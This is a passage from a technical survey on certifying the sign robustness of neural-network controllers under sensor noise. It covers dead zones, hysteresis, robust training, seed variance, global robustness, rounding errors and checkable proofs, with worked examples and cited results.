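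### Fragile but safe, robust but unstable

Local robustness and closed-loop safety can each hold without the other. An example is the unstable plant x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t with a sensor error of at most 0.5 and a controller that gives the command −1 if the reading is positive and +1 otherwise.

Near the target, the sign is fragile, because an error of 0.5 can flip it whenever |x| ≤ 0.5. The system is still safe there, since it can never leave the range from −1.75 to 1.75:

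- If |x| ≤ 0.5, even a wrong command takes the state no further than 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 from zero.
- If |x| is between 0.5 and 1.75, the command has the right sign, and the next state is at most 1.5 × 1.75 − 1 = 1.625 from zero.

Starting from 3, the state instead moves to 3.5, 4.25, 5.375 and so on without limit. The controller always pushes in the right direction, but too weakly. The robustness radius equals the state's distance from zero, so the sign becomes more robust as the state diverges. A local check with δ = 0.5 would therefore fail at states where the system is safe and succeed at every state of this diverging run. Noise of up to 0.5 cannot alter the run, by the proof for unchanged runs.

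## What can be changed when the sign is not robust?

An engineer who finds a harmful sign flip can change how the plant uses the network's output, or change the network itself. Changing how the output is used is easier to prove correct. It also keeps the network's weights the same, so earlier certificates for the network still hold, whereas a retrained network must be checked again.

### Dead zones

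With a dead zone, the fixed-step controller sends no command when the reading is close to zero. It still moves the state by s per step and reads it with an error of at most δ. For a reading y, the rule becomes:

- if y > w, step down;
- if y < −w, step up;
- otherwise, do nothing.

If w is at least δ, the controller never steps the wrong way, because a reading above w can only come from a state above zero. But a correct step may still overshoot the target so far that the controller has to step back. A threshold of w ≥ δ + s/2 prevents this:

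1. The controller steps down only if the reading is above w, so the state is above w − δ.
2. After the step, the state is above w − δ − s, and every later reading is above w − 2δ − s.
3. Since 2w ≥ 2δ + s, this is at least −w, so the controller does not step up.

For δ = 0.5 and s = 1, the threshold w is 1. With the same starting point (2.4) and reading errors as in the earlier run, the state moves to 0.4 in two steps and stops. Without the dead zone, it kept moving between −0.6 and 1.4. The drawback is that the state can stop up to w + δ = 1.5 away from the target.

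For a network, the threshold applies to the output. If the Lipschitz constant is L, a threshold of Lδ guarantees that every command above it in magnitude has the same sign as it would with exact readings. A dead zone also makes weaker certificates more useful. Suppose Aurora used the mean output instead of a random draw and kept its rate unchanged for outputs between −0.25 and 0.25. These are the thresholds in Zangooei and colleagues' check, so their proof for the middle 70% of the input ranges would show that no error up to 0.01 can turn an increase into a decrease there. But Aurora could no longer make adjustments smaller than about 0.6%.

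Heydari Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2026), in *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework*, measured the effect of two such rules on the motion planner of a 6,000 kg robot. The planner is a learned lookup table, not a neural network. One rule stops it from changing the rotation speed when the robot already points almost at its goal and is turning slowly. The other stops all rotation close to the goal. They call the first rule hysteresis, but it has no memory, so both rules are dead zones in the sense used here. In simulation, with the same lookup table throughout, they found:

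| | Without the rules | With both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of heading reversals | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| Time to goal | 58.3 s | 55.0 s |
| Position error | 4.1 cm | 3.5 cm |
| Commands changed by the rules | 0% | 2.5% |

The robot even arrived slightly sooner, so the dead zones had no visible cost in this task.

A dead zone is no help when doing nothing is dangerous. A vehicle heading straight for an obstacle has to pick a side.

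### Hysteresis

A controller with hysteresis stores its current direction. It switches from pushing down to pushing up only if the reading falls below −w, and from pushing up to pushing down only if the reading rises above w.

If w ≥ δ, noise alone cannot cause repeated reversals at a fixed state x:

1. Every reading lies between x − δ and x + δ, so two readings differ by at most 2δ.
2. Two reversals require one reading above w and one below −w, which differ by more than 2w.
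3. Since 2w ≥ 2δ, this is impossible, so the controller reverses at most once.

The threshold w must be at least δ. If it is smaller and x = 0, errors that alternate between δ and −δ reverse the command each time they change sign.

This prevents errors of 0.1 from keeping the vehicle on the centre line, as they did in the earlier example. With w = 0.1, a vehicle that is 0.01 to the left and steering left appears at most 0.09 to the right, so it keeps steering left. Each step takes it further from the line, so errors of at most 0.1 still cannot make it steer right.

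De Priester and colleagues' method finds the line where a trained controller's output changes sign and extends the region on each side across it, so that the two regions overlap. It then trains a separate network for each region, and the controller switches networks only when the sensor reading leaves the current network's region. Each network learns only one direction near the line, so it does not need a steep change of sign there. In their simulations, the vehicle passed the obstacle even when it started on the centre line, under the same noise that made it crash with the original controller.

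They state that the overlap must be wider than the size of the noise, δ. This is not enough if errors can go either way, because the proof above requires a total width 2w of at least 2δ. For example, suppose the overlap runs from −0.06 to 0.06 and the vehicle is at 0. Errors of 0.1 to alternate sides then reverse the steering every time, although the overlap is 0.12 wide. In their task of moving a point around a circle, the overlap was about 0.82 radians, more than enough for noise of 0.1. For the vehicle, they report only that the overlap was at least 0.11, so the successful runs do not rule out a failure under worst-case errors.

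Murillo-González and Poveda use hysteresis for a vehicle that estimates its position from camera images. The controller has two cost functions, each of which leads the vehicle to the target around one side of the obstacle. In their simulations, the controller could switch only if the value of the current function was at least 1.01 times that of the other, and it had to switch if the value was more than 1.1 times as large. They prove that the vehicle avoids the obstacle and ends up near the target if the position estimates are accurate enough. The vehicle also succeeded from both starting points in a test with random noise and a camera that failed half the time, even though these conditions exceeded the proof's limit on the error.

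Hysteresis also has drawbacks. With exact readings, s = 1 and w = 0.5, the fixed-step controller that started at 2.4 settles into the cycle −0.6, 0.4, 1.4, 0.4. Without hysteresis, it alternates between −0.6 and 0.4. Hysteresis makes the controller reverse half as often, but the swing is twice as wide. With noise, hysteresis raises the largest long-run error from δ + s to w + δ + s, because the controller responds later to a real change of side.

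The controller also has memory, so the same readings can lead to opposite commands, and a certificate for the network alone is no longer enough to prove the command's direction. The engineer has to check the switching rule for each stored direction, and a proof about a whole run must also specify the direction stored at the start.

### Filtering the readings

A filter averages out random errors before they reach the network. A common first-order low-pass filter computes

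new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × new reading.

With a = 0.2 and independent errors, the filter cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a third. But its estimate lags four steps behind a steadily changing reading. A pure delay of that length would raise the fixed-step controller's error limit from 1.5 to 5.5. The filter also doesn't reduce a constant error, so the worst-case δ stays the same.

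### Three changes to the training

The simplest way to train a controller is to make it imitate recorded commands by minimising the average squared difference between its output and those commands. This loss can be zero even if the sign flips nearby. Suppose the recorded command at x = 0.3 is 1 and δ = 0.1. The network correctly outputs 1 at 0.3, but −0.2 at 0.2. Three changes to the loss deal with this in different ways:

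- **Retraining on counterexamples** adds the flip to the training data with the command 1. The extra loss is (f(0.2) − 1)² = 1.44.
- **Training against worst-case perturbations** replaces the loss at 0.3 with the largest value of (f(x′) − 1)² for any x′ in the box. This is at least 1.44.
- **Limiting the Lipschitz constant** adds a penalty for steepness, λ·|f(x′) − f(0.3)| / |x′ − 0.3|, where λ sets its weight. For x′ = 0.2, it is 12λ.

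Retraining on counterexamples corrects the sign at the points that the verification program found, but the sign may then flip at nearby points. The engineer then has to check and retrain again, with no guarantee that this process ends.

Worst-case training instead searches for a new x′ at every update, usually with projected gradient descent. The search may miss the worst point, so a low loss does not prove that the sign is robust. It may also be impossible to make the sign robust around every training point. For example, the boxes around x = 0.15 and x = 0.3 overlap between 0.2 and 0.25. If the recorded command at 0.15 is −1, the two boxes require opposite signs in the overlap, and no network can give both for the same input.

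A wrong command caused by noise of size at most δ has strength at most Lδ, so lowering the Lipschitz constant L reduces this bound, but it does not by itself make the sign more robust. For example, halving all of a network's outputs halves both L and every margin, and the sign still flips at the same inputs. The sign becomes more robust only if the rest of the loss keeps the outputs away from zero. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on humanoid robots used Lipschitz limits mainly to reduce oscillation, and typically set the same limit for every direction of change in the readings.

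Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, add a penalty to the ordinary loss only when the network violates a stated rule. They compute the penalty at the worst x′ that a search finds. For the rule that the output must not be negative, it can be max(0, −f(x′)), which is 0.2 in the example. The penalty is zero once the sign is right, so it does not restrict the strength of the command.

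### The gliding drone

Kessler and colleagues tried such training on the glider that pitches down for outputs above 0.187 and up for outputs below it. They recorded 216 commands from a conventional controller that followed a straight descending line, and trained networks with just 11 ReLUs to imitate them. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with a loss that included the largest slope found by a worst-case search. They also checked networks trained with Flinkow and colleagues' method, using either DL2 or Gödel logic to turn a rule into a penalty.

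Two of the rules concern the direction of pitch. If the glider is at least a distance y* above the line, it must pitch down, and if it is at least y* below, it must pitch up. The table gives the smallest y* for which Marabou proved each rule:

| Rule | Ordinary training | Slope penalty | DL2 | Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when above the line | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Pitch up when below the line | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

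Training improved the result for the first rule but not for the second. Even the best result has little practical use, because one of the glider's position coordinates spans only about 41 in the training data. Kessler and colleagues call the guaranteed region too wide for real applications. A third rule, which required moderate commands close to the line, failed for both the ordinary network and the one with the slope penalty.

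They also checked whether small errors around each training point could change the output by more than a set limit. For errors of up to 0.001 in the rescaled readings, the share of points where the change was proven to stay within the strictest limit rose from 17.0% to 23.9%. With a limit ten times looser, it rose from 98.5% to 99.7%.

The networks differed most clearly in the closed loop. CORA, a reachability analysis program, proved that the network with the slope penalty brings the glider within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds, but could not prove this for the ordinary network. The proof covers a range of starting heights but only one value for each of the other five state variables. Kessler and colleagues caution that part of the difference may come from how well each network imitates the original controller, because they did not match the networks' accuracy.

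Flinkow and colleagues measured accuracy on the same glider with a larger network, which has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The table shows the results for DL2. The imitation error is the root-mean-square difference from the recorded commands, as a percentage of the output's range. The other columns give the share of test cases in which a gradient search found no violation:

| Rule used in training | Imitation error before | After | No violation found before | After |
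|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down far above the line | 3.0% | 5.5% | 34% | 98% |
| Moderate command near the line | 3.0% | 8.6% | 0% | 95% |
| Pitch up when diving fast near the line | 3.0% | 10.2% | 0% | 95% |
| Lipschitz constant at most 0.3 | 3.0% | 15.4% | 0% | 72% |

The Lipschitz limit reduced accuracy the most, and the rule about direction reduced it the least. This is plausible, because a rule about direction constrains the network less. However, a larger imitation error does not necessarily mean worse flight. According to Kessler and colleagues, the original controller's data do not contain the desired response to a fast dive, so a network that learns that response has to deviate from the data.

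These are test results, not proofs. Random samples would have made the ordinary network look much better, because it obeyed the first rule in 97% of them, compared with 34% in the gradient search.

### A robot that follows a track

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024), the same kind of training led to no proof. The network has about 234,000 parameters and finds the centre of a Lego road in greyscale camera images of 112 by 112 pixels. A small robot car uses the coordinates to steer. Bukhari and colleagues trained one version on 385 images in the ordinary way. For a second version, they added a penalty that applied when small pixel changes moved the predicted centre too far.

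In tests, the second version obeyed this limit much more often. Bukhari and colleagues then used several verification programs to try to prove that this version obeyed the limit. α,β-CROWN was unsuitable for a network with numerical outputs without modification to the program. Of four other programs, two did not support some of the network's operations, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown".

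Another program, NNV, bounded the predicted centre for one image. For changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, the horizontal coordinate lay between 9 and 107 for the ordinary network and between 8 and 107 for the other. If the car steers according to whether the centre is left or right of the image's middle, neither range determines the direction. For changes of up to 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. Bukhari and colleagues take this to mean that the network is sensitive, but the method may also produce wide bounds.

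They partly blame the network's design. Besides the hyperbolic tangent, it uses max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. Many verification programs cannot handle these either. An engineer who wants a proof should therefore choose the verification program before designing the network.

### Smoothness without a limit in every direction

Ahn and colleagues compared ways of smoothing controllers on the simulated hopper and walker described earlier. LipsNet++ penalises steepness in every direction. Their own method, CATS, penalises only the change in command between one state and the next, and increases the penalty gradually during training. For one of the two training algorithms they used, the averages over ten runs without sensor noise were:

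| Training | Hopper: reward | Hopper: oscillation | Walker: reward | Walker: oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,658 | 1.16 | 3,510 | 1.68 |
| LipsNet++ | 1,878 | 0.54 | 2,344 | 0.99 |
| CATS | 3,002 | 0.22 | 4,071 | 0.41 |

LipsNet++ reduced the oscillation but also lowered the reward by about a third. With the other training algorithm, the hopper's reward fell only slightly and the walker's did not fall, so LipsNet++ does not always lower the reward.

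CATS also made the controllers less sensitive to noise, although its penalty never compares a clean reading with a noisy one. Ahn and colleagues explain this by proving that if two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both of their commands towards the command for that next state, and so towards each other. Nearby states often, but not always, share possible next states, so the effect is not guaranteed, and none of these results certifies that the output keeps its sign under noise.

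### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten image classifiers for each of two tasks, changing only the seed. They used α,β-CROWN to check 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

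All ten networks for handwritten digits were about 99.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. α,β-CROWN certified an average of 54.3% of the images for errors of up to 0.007 per pixel, but the standard deviation across networks was 28.9 points. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the permitted error. A check that runs out of time counts as a failure, so some of this variation may reflect how easy each network is to verify.

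A certificate for one network is still valid despite this variation, but when two training methods are compared using one network each, the difference between them may be mostly luck. Kessler and colleagues' improvement from 46 to 30 comes from such a comparison, so it does not show that the slope penalty would help again with another seed. Le and Cao list 11 papers that report gains in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. All of these gains are smaller than the largest standard deviation for either task.

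Estimating the difference between two methods with a standard error of 5 points takes about 67 networks per method if the standard deviation between networks is 28.9 points, but only 3 if it is 5.9 points. The sources above do not measure this standard deviation for controllers, which usually have far fewer inputs than the 784 pixels of these images.

An engineer could train several networks from different random seeds and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after validation, and that the advantage may not carry over to other inputs. They split the 100 images into halves and measured how well the networks' results on one half correlated with those on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits but as low as 0.31 for Mars frost. With only 50 images per half, chance may partly explain the weak correlation. Choosing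 the best network is still reasonable if the engineer then checks it on new inputs and reports only those results.

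## How much of the real controller does a certificate cover?

A robustness certificate is a theorem about one network and one box of inputs, and it usually assumes exact arithmetic. The running controller also receives inputs that nobody checked, and sometimes noise larger than δ. Its processor rounds its calculations, and the solver that produced the certificate may contain bugs. Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy.

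### Inputs between the certified boxes

Certificates at many separate inputs prove nothing about the space between their boxes. Take a controller with one reading:

f(x) = 0.5 − 100·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 200·ReLU(x − 0.51) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.52)

The controller's output is 0.5 almost everywhere but drops to −0.5 at x = 0.51. For δ = 0.05, the sign is robust at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, but it flips between the two boxes, [0.35, 0.45] and [0.55, 0.65].

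Covering the whole input space with boxes is practical only when the controller takes few readings. If every reading runs from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.01, each box is 0.02 wide, so a full cover needs 50 boxes per reading. Five readings need about 312 million boxes, and the nine readings of Zangooei and colleagues' Aurora need about 2 × 10¹⁵. At a thousand checks per second, the five-reading case takes under four days and the nine-reading case about 62,000 years. Larger boxes reduce the number of checks far from the switching surface, but every box that touches the surface fails.

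### Two copies of the network

Global robustness covers all pairs of nearby inputs at once. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, call an output (δ, ε)-globally robust on a set of inputs X if the following holds for all x and x′ in X:

- if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε.

The definition limits the change in the output because requiring a fixed sign for all pairs would be too strict. If an output's absolute value exceeds ε, its sign is still δ-robust, as long as the true and measured readings both lie in X. After one proof before deployment, the controller can therefore compare the absolute value of each output with ε while it runs.

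A solver can find the smallest valid ε by comparing two copies of the network with the same weights. One copy takes x and the other x′, which differ by at most δ in each entry, and the solver maximises the difference between the two outputs. With n ReLUs per copy, there are up to 4ⁿ on-off patterns instead of the 2ⁿ for a single copy. The inputs also range over all of X, so the solver can work out few neurons' on-off states in advance.

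This makes exact answers slow to compute. On networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars, Reluplex took 2 seconds with 8 hidden neurons, 130 seconds with 12 and 8 hours with 16. A mixed-integer solver took 74 seconds with 32, but neither program finished within 24 hours with 64.

Wang and colleagues therefore compute an upper limit on ε. They add a variable for each neuron that holds the difference between its values in the two copies. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so if the numbers entering a neuron differ by at most 0.15, the numbers leaving it do too. Their example is the network

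f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) − ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂))

with readings between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.1:

1. The number entering each hidden neuron changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15.
2. The number leaving it therefore changes by at most 0.15.
3. The output changes by at most 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3.

The exact maximum is 0.2. Interval bounds on each copy separately show only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1.5, which allows a difference of 1.5.

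This method took 50 seconds on the network with 64 neurons. On the smaller networks, where the exact answer is known, its limit was 13% to 40% too high. On an image classifier with 5,824 neurons, it took 3.5 hours, and its limit was almost three times the largest change that a gradient search found.

Splitting into cases tightens such bounds. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on whether the difference at a neuron is positive or negative, instead of whether the neuron is on or off. They tried 230 global problems on the ACAS Xu networks, with δ = 0.1 and 420 seconds per problem. Bounds without splitting solved 42. Splitting on differences solved another 67, while splitting on single neurons added at most 12. More than half of the problems remain unsolved, and some may have counterexamples.

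For classifiers, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, compare two ways to exempt inputs close to a boundary, based on the network's confidence. In a controller with one output, the size of the output can replace confidence. For nearby inputs x and x′, the two rules then become:

- **Asymmetric:** if f(x) ≥ μ, then f(x′) > 0.
- **Symmetric:** if f(x) ≥ μ, then f(x′) > −μ.

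Aurora's region-wide check used the symmetric rule, which allows the output to drop from 3 to −0.2. The asymmetric rule forbids that drop, and passing a check under it would prove local robustness wherever the output's magnitude is at least μ. Both rules have matching versions for negative outputs. Athavale and colleagues introduced the symmetric rule because the asymmetric one can fail even for networks that seem secure. Their program handled networks with up to 500 ReLUs, compared with 15 for the previous method.

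### A car that estimates distance from a camera

Wang and colleagues applied their method to a simulated car that follows another. A network estimates the distance d from a small colour image, and a formula turns d and the car's speed v into an acceleration:

u = 0.3617·(d − 1.2) − 0.8582·(v − 0.4)

The car is safe while the distance is between 0.5 and 1.9 and the speed between 0.1 and 0.7. Every pixel value may be off by up to 2/255, or two brightness steps out of 255. The argument for safety has three parts:

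1. The twin-network method proves that such errors change the estimated distance by at most 0.0568.
2. The network also makes mistakes on unaltered images. The largest in the dataset was 0.0730, so the total error is at most 0.0568 + 0.0730 = 0.1298.
3. A calculation of an invariant set shows that the car stays safe if the total error never exceeds 0.14.

Less than half of the 0.1298 is proved, because 0.0730 of it is the network's worst error on a sample of images. The argument fails if the network's error on any unaltered image exceeds 0.0832, which is only 14% higher. The limits on the car model's errors are also unproved, since they come from simulations.

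The bound also shows when the car might brake instead of accelerating. A distance error of 0.1298 changes the acceleration by at most 0.3617 × 0.1298, or about 0.047. If the speed reading is exact, as the study assumes, only commands no larger than that in magnitude can have the wrong sign.

In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with deliberately altered images, the distance error never exceeded 0.14. With pixel errors of 5/255, the distance error sometimes exceeded 0.14, but the car stayed safe. At 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

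### How often noise leaves the box

How often noise exceeds δ depends on its distribution. Suppose five sensors have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the engineer sets δ = 3σ:

1. One reading stays within 3σ with probability 0.9973.
2. All five do so with probability 0.9973⁵ ≈ 0.9866.
3. About 1.3% of the inputs therefore lie outside the box. At ten inputs per second, that is some 480 an hour.

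A wider box reduces this number quickly:

| δ | Share of inputs outside the box | At ten inputs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 1.3% | 480 per hour |
| 4σ | 0.03% | 11 per hour |
| 5σ | 0.0003% | one every 10 hours |
| 6σ | 0.000001% | one every four months |

The last rows are less reliable, because real noise is rarely Gaussian that far from the mean, and a few thousand test readings are too few to check whether it is. Going from 3σ to 6σ also doubles the width of the band around the switching surface where no certificate is possible.

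An input outside the box does not have to flip the sign. How often it does depends on the controller:

- If the output is the sum of all five readings plus a constant, a certificate for 3σ requires an output above 15σ. The errors add up to a standard deviation of only about 2.2σ, so the chance of a flip is about one in 100 billion.
- If the output depends on just one reading, with a weight of 1, an output slightly above 3σ is enough for a certificate. Noise then flips the sign about 49 times an hour.

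Guarantees for whole runs are less likely to apply. The earlier proof that noise leaves a run unchanged requires every input in the run to stay within its box. For a run of 1,000 steps, the probability of this is about one in 740,000 with δ = 3σ and 99.7% with δ = 5σ.

### Bias and failed sensors

Some sensor errors are biased, meaning they don't average to zero. If every sensor in the example also reads too high by σ, the share of inputs outside the 3σ box rises from 1.3% to about 11%, or 3,900 an hour. Increasing δ by the size of the bias brings the count back below 480 an hour. But this requires a known limit on the bias, and the bias may grow as the sensor ages.

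A loose wire can make a sensor's reading drop to zero or jump to the top of its range, and a δ large enough to cover such errors would leave almost no input with a robust sign. The engineer can instead install three sensors for each quantity and give the network the middle reading. If one sensor fails in any way and the other two are within δ of the true value, the middle reading either comes from a working sensor or lies between the two working sensors' readings. It is therefore also within δ of the true value, so the network's certificate still applies.

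Three sensors help even when none has failed. In the Gaussian example without bias, the middle readings leave the 3σ box only about twice an hour instead of 480 times. This calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, but ice on all three sensors or a shared power supply can shift their readings together.

### Rounding on the device

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can give slightly different results. A network's output can therefore depend on the processor and the order in which it adds numbers. Let η be the largest difference between the device's output and the exact one. If the exact output is at least c throughout the box, the device's output is at least c − η, so the certificate also holds for the device if c is above η. For the toy controller at δ = 0.3, CROWN's bound of 0.125 would still guarantee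 a positive output with a rounding error of 0.12.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend this idea to the closed loop. They target fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as integers with the binary point in a set place and suits cheap hardware. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with a rule for safe commands and a computer-checked proof that the system stays safe forever if every command obeys it.
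2. Allow errors up to a chosen limit in the readings or the command, and check that every state still has a command that is safe despite them.
3. Prove that the network always chooses such a command.
4. Let a program called Daisy choose the number of bits for each value, so that the rounding error stays within the limit.

Step 2 can reveal that a proved rule is unusable. Suppose a robot may only move towards a wall, and the rule limits its speed so that it never reaches the wall before the next command. Once the robot touches the wall, the only safe speed is exactly zero, and even a tiny error causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because small errors can still add up. The rule becomes robust if the robot may also reverse.

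Teuber and colleagues found a similar flaw in an existing safety proof for cruise control. The proof relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum strength. They repaired the rule and verified a network with 256 ReLUs in 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for exact arithmetic.

Tolerance to errors also saves computation. A 32-bit version of a simple controller for the robot had a rounding error of at most 0.0000054. The safety proof allowed an error of up to 0.25, so Daisy could reduce the values to 17 bits or fewer, which cut the running time from 68 processor cycles to 30.

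In another version of the cruise control, the network picks one of three accelerations. Rounding always changes the choice for some inputs at the boundary between two accelerations, so Teuber and colleagues ask where the choice changes. They proved that the car stays safe with errors of up to 0.01. Their method assumes a limit δ on sensor error, so it cannot correct a δ that is too small.

### Rounding in the solver

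Solvers also round their own calculations, and the error can produce a false proof that the output keeps its sign. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents ways to find inputs that contradict proofs produced by two verification programs.

The remedy is directed rounding, in which a program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact value. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, built a solver called JET on this principle in 2026. They compared it with existing programs on nine of the competition problems that encode 3-SAT formulas, with a limit of five minutes each. They switched off the gradient searches for counterexamples, so that only the solvers themselves were under test:

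| Program | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor with directed rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every wrong answer was a false proof that no counterexample exists. JET gave no wrong answers, but both of its answers were counterexamples, so it proved no properties here. PyRAT was also slow with directed rounding.

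These problems are an extreme test because, in the 3-SAT construction given earlier, the output is exactly zero at a solution and never negative, so even a tiny rounding error can hide the flip. A controller whose smallest output is 0.1 can tolerate much larger rounding errors. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN answered all 100 problems of this type correctly, but it used settings chosen for the competition that combined a mixed-integer solver with a search for counterexamples. This is a reason for engineers to leave the search switched on.

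One can also verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave correct verdicts on 162 and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another verifier, PeSCo, wrongly declared ten properties true.

### Proofs that a small program can check

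Solvers can have ordinary programming errors as well. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that an attacker can exploit flaws in earlier certification programs. Some of these programs use power iteration, which estimates a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too low and the certified radius is too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved its code correct.

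Verifying a large solver directly is much harder, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it close to infeasible for a mature one. The solver can instead output a proof that a much simpler program checks. When the solver concludes that no counterexample exists, the proof described in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is a tree of the solver's case splits. Each final case has a list of multipliers that combine its inequalities into a contradiction.

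The toy controller at δ = 0.36 needs only one split. Its first neuron is always on, and a flip would require an output of at most zero:

- **Second neuron on:** the inequalities are 0.64 − x₁ ≤ 0, 0.14 − x₂ ≤ 0 and 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≤ 0. Multiplying them by 0.5, 1.5 and 1 and adding the results gives 0.03 ≤ 0.
- **Second neuron off:** the inequalities are 0.64 − x₁ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ≤ 0. The multipliers 2, 1 and 1 give 0.78 ≤ 0.

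Both results are false, so no flip exists. The solver has to find the multipliers, but the checker only multiplies and adds. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as fractions so that the checker can use exact arithmetic. If a rounding error in the solver makes a proof wrong, the checker will then reject it.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check each case grows in proportion to the size of the inequalities and multipliers. The number of cases is the bigger problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Marabou's proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Marabou can produce these proofs for several activation functions, including ReLU. Its built-in checker is ordinary code,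 so *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends an external checker, ideally one that has been proved correct.

### TorchLean

Engineers usually convert a trained network to another file format before verifying it. The conversion can change details such as the order or scaling of the inputs, so a correct proof can be about the wrong network. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with Lean, a proof assistant whose small core checks every step of a mathematical proof. The engineer defines the network once, inside Lean, and the program that runs the network, the bounds on its output and the property to prove all refer to this definition.

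TorchLean can compute interval and CROWN bounds itself. For tighter bounds, an outside solver such as α,β-CROWN supplies the intervals, lines, slopes and on-off conditions, and Lean checks them by repeating each step. If the check succeeds, the property holds for the network as Lean defines it, even if the solver has bugs.

The results so far are modest. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, TorchLean certified 318 of 360 test images against errors of up to 0.02, in about 0.03 milliseconds each. A linear classifier is the easiest case, since its radius has an exact formula. On 30 competition problems with a multi-layer network, Lean's own bounds proved 6. An outside α-CROWN program found bounds for 13, but Lean had not yet checked those bounds. George and colleagues are still working on a version of α,β-CROWN's full search inside Lean.

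Modeling rounding exactly is very slow. In one experiment with a neural network controller, a short search for counterexamples took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic. The 30 competition checks instead used fast built-in arithmetic, which Lean's core cannot reason about. The proofs also don't cover code for graphics processors. For both, the engineer has to test or assume that the hardware's behavior matches the definition.

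### What safety standards recommend

Fink and colleagues name three recent documents that deal with machine learning in safety-critical systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. According to their review, all three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems and a similar way of arriving at the property to verify:

1. A safety engineer derives high-level requirements from an analysis of the risks.
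2. A control engineer turns them into a concrete specification, such as a temperature range.
3. An expert in formal methods translates the specification into a property that a verification program can check.

A robustness certificate belongs to the third step, but the choice of δ and the inputs to cover depends on the first two. If the control engineer overlooks a sensor's bias, the solver will correctly prove a property that does not protect the plant. Fink and colleagues expect several rounds of revision before the specification is right, partly because the three specialists use different technical languages.

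The process industry, which includes chemical plants, has less guidance. Its plants use safety instrumented systems, which are separate systems that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. When Fink and colleagues reviewed the industry's functional safety standard, IEC 61511, in 2025, it did not cover neural networks in these systems. An engineer who wants to use a network there cannot rely on the standard to judge how strong a robustness certificate is as evidence.
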